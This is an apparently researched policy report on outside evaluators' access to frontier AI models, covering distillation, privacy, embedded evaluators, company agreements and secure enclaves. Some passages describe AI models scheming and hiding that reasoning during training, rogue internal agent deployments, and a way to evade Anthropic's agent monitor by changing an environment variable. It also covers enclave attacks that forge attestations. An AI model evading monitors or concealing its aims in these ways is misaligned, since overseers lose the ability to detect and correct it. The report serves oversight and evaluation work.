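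Researchers have long known that someone can copy all or part of a model by using its outputs. The RUSI report cites work from 2016 in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues stole machine learning models by querying the online services that ran them. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial language model. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table with *V* rows and *h* columns, which produces a score for each of the *V* words or word fragments it knows. Since *h* is usually far smaller than *V*, the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists of scores can count those directions to find the width of the model, and can then work out the table except for an unknown change of coordinates, but not the rest of the model.

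Copying a model's abilities through distillation takes far more queries but less ingenuity. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of requests since late 2024, and that this was the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly used ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide a customer's identity, and premium subscriptions shared between teams of developers.

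China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report its view that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and that the US was applying a double standard. Their newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*, also complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The advisory contains at least one error: it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This error does not refute the rest of the advisory, and the ministry did more to defend distillation as normal than to deny that the companies did it. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale in this case and to the evasion of the American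 companies' restrictions.

The companies allegedly bought access, directly or through middlemen. If a rival can extract billions of tokens as a customer, refusing a university group that wants to send a few hundred thousand prompts does very little to protect the developer. Researchers are also easier to control than anonymous customers, because the developer knows their names, can set a quota and can ban distillation in the contract.

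Defences against distillation may make ordinary customer access less useful for research. The agencies advise companies to look for unusually heavy use from new accounts, and to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected distillers. An academic who opens an account and sends thousands of automated prompts could look much like a distiller, and might then publish findings based on answers the company had altered. A separate, approved channel for researchers would avoid this problem.

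But researchers often want more access than customers get, which strengthens the competition argument. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The US agencies list extracting this reasoning among the more advanced distillation tactics, and METR treats the hidden reasoning it receives as sensitive. An evaluator who can read the full reasoning has the same material a distiller would want to steal. The same is true of complete word probabilities, which make distillation more efficient and reveal part of the model's structure.

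A human evaluator reading a few thousand transcripts would not give a rival much to train on, but a thief with a stolen key might, by collecting hidden reasoning in bulk. METR's March incident shows that heavy use of an evaluator's key can go unnoticed for weeks. Strict quotas would reduce this risk with little effect on most studies. The developer could also let evaluators read the reasoning only on its own machines. Because such safeguards are available, a developer can justify tighter conditions on access to richer outputs but seldom a refusal.

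Methods are harder to protect. A description of how a company filters its training data might fit on one page, so a quota would not help, and an evaluator who has understood it can remember it after leaving. Hurel and colleagues suggest telling people only what they need to know and using contracts with non-compete clauses, though neither measure would fully protect a method. Developers accept a similar risk when they hire engineers who may later leave for a rival, but they get the engineers' work in return, while an evaluator may bring them only bad publicity.

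The public may gain more than the company does when outside researchers get access. After working with the internal models and non-public information of four companies, METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It could not have established this with only a customer's API access. Competition is still a good reason for a developer to withhold training methods from researchers who don't need them to answer their question. If they do need them, the developer has to weigh a possible commercial loss against a possible danger to everyone else, and it has an obvious stake in the decision.

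### What developers owe their users

If a developer mishandles its chat logs, users suffer even though they had no say in how the logs were handled. Removing account names often isn't enough to protect them, because people mention their employers, towns and relatives in their conversations.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation turns part of this duty into specific obligations. A company that shares personal data needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. It must share no more than the purpose requires and keep the data secure. Information about health, religion, politics or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots, gets extra protection. But the regulation treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if suitable safeguards are in place. Anonymous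 information falls outside the regulation, although data with the names replaced by codes usually does not count as anonymous if someone could still work out who the people are.

Data protection law sets conditions for sharing logs rather than simply forbidding it, and how hard they are to meet depends on the study. A researcher who wants to know what share of conversations mention self-harm can use the approach that LinkedIn and Dailymotion tried, in which no outsider reads anyone's messages. The company still needs a lawful basis, because it is processing personal data.

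Some studies require reading users' conversations. A psychologist who wants to judge whether a chatbot responded well to people in crisis would learn little from totals, and an automatic classifier might miss what matters most. Similarly, NTIA notes that checking whether an AI system discriminates between loan applicants may require the applicants' personal data. It adds that researchers can already reduce the risk by collecting less data, disguising sensitive details before storing them and submitting their plans to an ethics board. A developer could also ask users for permission, although those who agree may differ from those who don't. If none of this would protect people well enough, privacy is a sound reason to refuse that study, but this doesn't justify refusing a study that needs only totals.

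### Which worries technology can address

Privacy-enhancing technologies control where data goes and who can see it, so they help most when a developer fears that weights or logs will leave its systems. They help much less when the concern is what someone will learn from the results, because the purpose of the research is to learn something.

| The worry | Data leaving, or people learning? | How much the technology helps | What else helps |
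|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the model's weights | Data leaving | A lot, if the weights stay in an enclave | Access on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data leaves |
| A thief steals an evaluator's keys or transcripts | Data leaving | Somewhat, since the evaluator stores less | Keys that expire, spending limits, security checks |
| Outsiders see users' conversations | Data leaving | A lot for statistics, little if someone has to read the messages | Consent, ethics review, removal of personal details |
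| A rival trains on the model's answers | Data leaving, in the form of the answers themselves | Little, because the evaluator usually needs the answers | Quotas and monitoring |
| An evaluator learns how the company trains its models | People learning | Little, if the study depends on knowing the method | Confidentiality agreements, telling people only what they need to know |
| Test results show attackers what works | People learning | Little | Vetting, care over what evaluators publish |
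| An evaluator misuses a model without safeguards | People learning | Somewhat, if the model runs only approved tests | Vetting, logging, short periods of access |
| The model breaks into other systems during a test | Neither | Little, because hiding data does not restrain a model | Isolated test systems |

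## The case for placing evaluators inside the company

A frontier model's safety depends partly on how its developer trains it, what work the developer gives it internally and whether anyone notices when it misbehaves. An outsider who tests the finished model in an enclave learns little about any of this. Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that outsiders can study these things properly only from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. They accept that evaluators will see secrets, and want to control what the evaluators take away and publish.

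### What remote tests miss

In September 2026 Apollo Research criticised the usual practice of testing a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time. If the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, it could already have started a rogue deployment or tampered with the training of its successor. A late test can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

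Tests during training can reveal how a model's behavior changes. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite a study of how often OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be taking a test. The figure rose from 2% to more than 20% over one stage of training. They warn that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can also grow during training. If the model then learns to describe its reasoning innocently, those signs can become hidden, and someone who tested only the final version would see nothing wrong.

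This is a good argument for testing checkpoints but a weaker one for placing evaluators inside the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer checkpoints through an API, as it does released models, and that evaluators could begin by writing tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. Apollo Research's claim that embedded evaluators are "necessary" is therefore too strong for this kind of test.

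The claim is more convincing for a company's own practices. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the flaws the employee found was that the system monitored only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, gave an agent's activity a different label, and the monitor then ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

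In principle, a researcher could have found this flaw remotely with software like PySyft, by sending code that compared everything the agents did with the part the monitor had checked. But the researcher would first have had to suspect a difference and know which records to compare. METR's employee learned what to ask by working with the system. A developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators to explore, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time.

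Working on site doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation. During their six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research could ask staff how they had put the data together and request fuller transcripts when the first set proved inadequate, but they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for such a small team, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

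### Security inside the building

Of the five benefits of embedding that Charnock and colleagues list, "deeper access under stronger security controls" bears most directly on developers' reasons for refusal. A remote evaluator usually needs credentials that work over the internet and may lose them, as METR lost its API key in March. An evaluator in the developer's office can use a company laptop in a locked room, so that no credentials leave the building.

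Other industries already work this way. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room at the bank they inspect and read-only access to its systems. In patent lawsuits, one side may examine the other's source code on a secured computer that logs each visit, but it may not take copies away.

The claim about security holds for weights, keys and files, but not for knowledge. Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators on site will come across more sensitive information than remote ones, some of it by accident. They may overhear a conversation or hear something from an employee who would never have put it in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, screening their notes before they leave, and barring them for a time from joining a competitor. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid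 work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less likely than an engineer to carry secrets to a rival, since an engineer may be free to move there directly. That is plausible, but any risk from evaluators adds to the risk from engineers.

Placing evaluators inside the company reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk that outsiders learn how the company trains its models. Privacy-enhancing technologies also do little to prevent outsiders from learning this, so neither approach will fully reassure a developer that worries mainly about its methods.

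Such a developer might still agree, because embedded evaluators can help it as well as bring bad publicity. They may find a weakness before it causes an incident. If an incident does happen, they can start investigating at once because they already know the systems and have signed the contracts. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach had "temporarily slowed model development" and been very costly, which gives some idea of what an early warning would be worth.

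Charnock and colleagues say more bluntly that developers will largely have to accept the risk of evaluators finding something embarrassing, since finding such things is the purpose of the evaluation. They also see a problem with voluntary participation, because a company that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment and legal trouble that a company that refuses them avoids.

### Seven choices that decide how much embedding is worth

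"Embedded" can describe anything from a brief guided visit to a permanent team. The GovAI paper breaks the arrangement down into seven questions, and recommends an answer to each:

1. **What may evaluators examine?** At a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and whether models are aligned.
2. **How do they gather information?** They should be able to use the company's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. If the company refuses a request, it should give a reason.
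3. **How long do they stay?** Continuously, if possible, because models and safeguards change so quickly. The alternatives are a fixed period or a flexible one.
4. **When do assessments happen?** A company could hold them when it likes, at regular intervals or after particular events, or evaluators could arrive unannounced. The paper wants serious incidents to prompt extra investigations.
5. **On what terms?** Both sides should agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
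6. **What does the public learn?** Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. At the other extreme, the public might never hear that an assessment took place.
7. **Who hears about serious problems?** A senior employee responsible for safety should answer for the company's response, and unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the worst should go to a government body.

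Some of the options would undo the benefits of others. For example, according to the paper, an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the most important findings. By the paper's own account, nobody seems to have tried an embedded assessment of security controls and permissions, so it is unclear how one would work in practice.

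### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to slow frontier development. He said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

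Evaluators welcomed the pledges cautiously. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of the month, that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a specific safety claim made by a developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories promised to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That is much looser than what the two chief executives had pledged, because a company could partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

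On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. METR can also publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

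OpenAI announced its agreements with the four organisations on 16 November, and each has its own subject. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will study how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which specialises in understanding models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

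| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Internal tools and systems, at close to the level of the company's own risk-assessment team | Material selected for each study. For example, Transluce gets a handful of models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
| For how long | An ongoing arrangement, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
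| Who may redact | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but under Apollo Research's terms not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What may be published | METR's conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | The evaluators' reports, and how redactions affected them. Transluce may publish no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

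Anthropic's terms let evaluators see more than OpenAI's do, but OpenAI's cover more organisations. Neither company's terms guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In the first report under Anthropic's new terms, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially awkward for OpenAI because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that some of the worst risks arise before release, when only the company is using a model. Transluce can study at least one such model. It can't publish what it finds, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

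### The conditions that evaluators want

On 18 September, shortly after the two pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also included staff of METR and Transluce, who had a professional interest in the terms.

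The letter sets five minimum conditions. Evaluators must be independent of the company, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different kinds of expertise, and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Finally, they should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

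The letter's signatories cite privacy, security and intellectual property mostly as reasons to redact a report before publication. They would allow a time-limited redaction process to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. They make only one exception to the access itself, for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. So even people who want evaluators to see nearly everything inside a company don't ask for free access to users' conversations.

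Both companies have kept broader redaction rights than the letter allows. Anthropic can remove any non-public information from METR's report, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". Both rights therefore cover a company's unpublished mistakes, even if revealing them would harm no critical interest. OpenAI's terms are better on access to the board, since Transluce can raise a concern directly with the Safety and Security Committee if executives don't resolve it.

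### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators can learn things from staff that no document records, but OpenAI's terms limit when they can publish what they hear. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's explanation that Apollo may publish information based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming the information on the company's behalf, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

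Suppose an engineer mentions at lunch that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if the monitor's records showed the gap. Without either, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions were weaker as a result.

The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from hearsay, since an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story. But the company is least likely to confirm the most embarrassing remarks. Independent proof is also hardest to find for unwritten habits, which are much of the reason for interviewing staff. Managers also learn from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and perhaps who it was.

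Employees had reason to worry about this after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news came out on 1 October, six weeks before OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

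The connection with METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with the group. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruitment work and then failed to act on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

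Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, so their former colleagues could not tell what was allowed. They denied leaking to the press and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI replied that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also denied having abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

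These accounts don't give details of the alleged violations, so they can't show whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four organisations it admitted in November, so the researchers' worst fears did not come true. But the episode probably damaged embedded evaluation, whoever was right. If the three did nothing wrong, their colleagues have learned that they can be dismissed for helping an evaluator. If they did break the rules, working closely with outsiders led experienced staff to share more than they should have, which is what developers say they fear. In both cases, written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would help.

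### How much access, for how long, and from whom

Critics of the new arrangements complain that companies decide what evaluators see. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge and that OpenAI seems to be retreating from it. He is still glad that OpenAI is running the pilots without being forced to, and he considers the chosen organisations good choices.

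The best reply is that evaluators can disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's reports will include the questions it could not assess. Readers can then judge how far to trust a reassuring result. A limited study can also answer a narrow question well. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

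The company can also revoke access. National laws provide for on-site examination of banks and nuclear plants, but an AI company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can decline to invite them back. A public pledge gives some protection, because a company that breaks it will have to explain why. But this protection is weakest when the company most wants to hide something, because what evaluators would reveal may hurt its reputation more than breaking the pledge.

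METR's independence has also drawn criticism because of its social ties to the companies. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Its co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and is Dario Amodei's sister. People also move between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now assesses the company that dismissed him. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI.

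These ties do not show that anyone has softened a finding. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and altered none of their conclusions, even though the company could have vetoed their review. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people have worked at a developer or know people there. Companies can reduce the problem by admitting several evaluators with different backgrounds. OpenAI's terms include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Still, ties matter more when a company has redacted the evidence, because readers must then rely on the evaluator's judgement.

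### Trusting people rather than machines

Developers have now let outsiders see internal models, raw reasoning and training records. They protected this material with contracts, company hardware, staff vetting and the right to redact, and the published terms do not rely on privacy-enhancing technologies. This is more direct evidence than the enclave pilots against the claim that a company cannot give deep access safely, because the material was valuable and included some of what developers say they most need to protect.

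Embedding evaluators also reverses the reasoning behind Trask's proposal. Trask wanted companies to judge the question so that they would not have to judge the researcher. A company that embeds an evaluator judges the researcher carefully and can then place fewer limits on the questions. Apollo Research describes the evaluator as an independent third party who reviews the sensitive material and reports only the conclusion, a description that would also fit an enclave. But unlike a program that runs only approved code, a person can notice something unexpected and follow it up.

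Vetting, equipping and supervising each visitor takes a lot of work, and few organisations have the expertise and staff to take part. Embedding could hardly accommodate hundreds of academics, most of whom have narrower questions anyway. The open letter calls embedding a complement to broader access for independent researchers rather than a replacement.

Privacy technology is therefore most useful where embedding works badly. Researchers whom a company has no particular reason to trust could use it to ask statistical questions about users' conversations, which even the open letter would shield from embedded evaluators. It could also make some tests easier to repeat. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Few outsiders can repeat what six people did in Anthropic's offices, but a second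 team could rerun a test in an enclave if the developer allowed it.

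## Whether secure enclaves can protect a frontier model during a test

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they do not fully trust. That company might copy the customer's data, or run a different program and send back invented results. Testing a frontier model is harder, because two organisations put secrets into the same enclave and each needs protection from the other as well as from the computer's owner.

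### One test from start to finish

Suppose a government institute wants to put secret biology questions to a developer's unreleased model. Trask and colleagues, in their report on the Gemini pilot, describe the machinery in enough detail to follow such a test through:

1. The institute and the developer agree on the software and on what may leave the enclave, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.
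2. One of them starts the enclave on a suitable server. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip also creates a new key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a report that lists these fingerprints. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
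4. The institute and the developer each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expected. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the institute sends the questions, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The signed report makes this possible by including a public key that the enclave generated when it started.
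6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to whoever should receive it, and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

With PySyft the order is slightly different. The chip measures PySyft itself, and the two sides then upload and approve their code. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but is supposed to have no other power over it.

### What each side still has to trust

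Both sides have to trust the chip makers, usually two of them for a large model, because the main processor and the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) each sign their own report. If a manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, its signatures would no longer prove anything. The manufacturer also writes the lowest layers of software and keeps them closed, so nobody outside can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues answer that these layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud company cannot use them to target one victim. But according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in early 2025 in how AMD's chips checked this software, which could have let an attacker load a malicious version.

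Someone also has to read the rest of the code, because a matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the software, but the original software may itself leak data. To connect a fingerprint to code that people have read, an outsider must build the program from its public source and get the same fingerprint. Outsiders could not do this with the operating system in the Gemini pilot, because each build used private signing keys that only Google had. AVERI could see that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but had to rely on others' checks that this version came from the published source.

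Experience with commercial products suggests that reviewers will find many mistakes. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise users' messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Another firm, Cure53 (2026), examined an enclave-based AI service from ExpressVPN and found that the users' software did not verify the signature on the attestation, so the signature gave no protection.

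Developers can fix mistakes like these, and Trail of Bits describes how Meta's were fixed. But WhatsApp's enclave runs the same service for everyone, so one long review protects millions of people. An evaluator may bring new code to every test, and each new program needs its own review.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model, because if the model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the measurements they describe happen as the software loads, so detecting such tampering would require continuing to measure the software while the model runs.

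### Audits that the public can check

An attestation can also convince people who took no part in the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a way for ordinary users to confirm that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested. The audit runs in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the final score. This statement goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which loads the model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the audit.

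This would close a gap in the GPT-2 trial, in which a company could have tested one model and sold another. It would also require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves, a much bigger commitment than briefly lending a model. Some companies have started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved. Anthropic has also published a design. It has committed to building a prototype that can tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting held by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety.

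The Cambridge prototype was very slow. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors, and had to compress Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to make it fit. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $5.80 in the enclave. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again.

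Testing a compressed model can also understate what the original can do. The proposal lets a developer compress a large model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one, so that an audit of the small version can stand in for an audit of the original. But the statement does not show that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the original 58.9%. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that the tested model came from its product even if the product was noticeably more capable.

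The design in *Attestable Audit* (October 2026) avoids the slow processors by running the model on GPUs that support enclaves, behind a server program whose source code is public. The server computes a fingerprint of the secret weights and includes it in the attestation. Outsiders can trust the fingerprint because they can read the code that produced it, and the audit certifies a score for the weights with that fingerprint.

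### How much an enclave slows a model down

Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version on GPUs might have an overhead as low as five times. A year later, that guess looks too pessimistic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of several models on a server with eight Nvidia B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they ran each model with the protection on and off on the same machine. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard software not adapted for enclaves lost 34 to 39% in one test on a single GPU.

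The gap between 3% and 39% makes sense once one knows where the delay comes from. Encryption hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows the messages that the GPU exchanges with the main processor and with other GPUs. Each instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to send. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

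Without protection the step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay made it about 50% longer. The remedy is to record the sequence of instructions once and have the GPU replay it on a single command. In a simplified experiment, recording all the instructions cut the time for a protected step from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

This also explains why Pour Demain's study of a model's internal activity ran 33 to 38% slower in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) explain in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the research tool must copy out the activity as each layer runs. It can't do this during a replay, so it turns the recording off. When they turned the recording off without using the tool, the slowdown was already 33%. They think a better version of the tool could keep the recording for layers the researcher is not studying.

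Enclaves will slow some kinds of test more than the headline figures suggest. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% when the 229-billion-parameter model wrote answers of about 2,000 tokens, but 14% when the answers were 256 tokens. A multiple-choice exam, in which the model reads a long question and replies with one letter, would presumably be among the cases with larger slowdowns. Training on eight GPUs usually took 10 to 13% longer, so an evaluator fine-tuning a model inside an enclave might expect a similar delay.

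Even with a 39% loss of speed, a ten-hour test would take a little over sixteen hours. Developers can therefore no longer reasonably cite slowness as a reason to refuse an enclave test, at least for a model that fits on one server.

### Models that need more than one server

The largest model in an enclave test described so far is GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain studied. It has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight Nvidia H200s in a single server. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters. Each of their B200s has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold nearly 1.5 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model would fit in that memory at one byte per parameter, with some room left for answering questions, but not at two bytes.

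*AViD Workshop 2026* says that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Normally, GPUs in different servers exchange data directly over the network. Nvidia's protection blocks this route, so the data has to go through the main processor at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this detour would add. They expect a new industry standard to allow protected direct connections eventually, but the hardware and software they used did not yet support it.

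They measured the speed of the encrypted links between GPUs and assumed that the encryption worked, so they did not test security either. A speed test also cannot settle whether the timing of messages reveals a model's design, which the GPT-2 trial had left open. Beers and Toner were therefore about half right that only engineering remained. Protected links between the GPUs in one server now exist and are fast, but the timing problem still needs research.

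### Attacks that cost less than $1,000

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three need physical access to the server. Battering RAM and WireTap work only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on machines with its successor, DDR5, and therefore against the newest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

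TEE.fail exposed cryptographic keys, including secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a key can sign a false report. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI programs with no enclave protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. In the biology test above, the developer would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send its weights to a computer whose owner could read them.

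*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that the attacker must also take control of the server's operating system. That is a serious obstacle for an intruder, but not for the organisation that owns the server, which already controls the operating system and has physical access to the machine.

Intel and AMD both published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies consider attacks by someone with physical access to be outside what these products are designed to stop. That position is defensible when the customer is a bank that rents space in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers and other tenants, but it is less help when two organisations suspect each other and one of them owns the machine.

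Flaws that an update can fix are less worrying than TEE.fail, for which no safer version exists. The signed report shows which version of the manufacturer's software is running, so a careful user can reject old ones. But fixable flaws have been frequent. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists several between 2023 and 2025, including a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights.

### Why it matters where the server is

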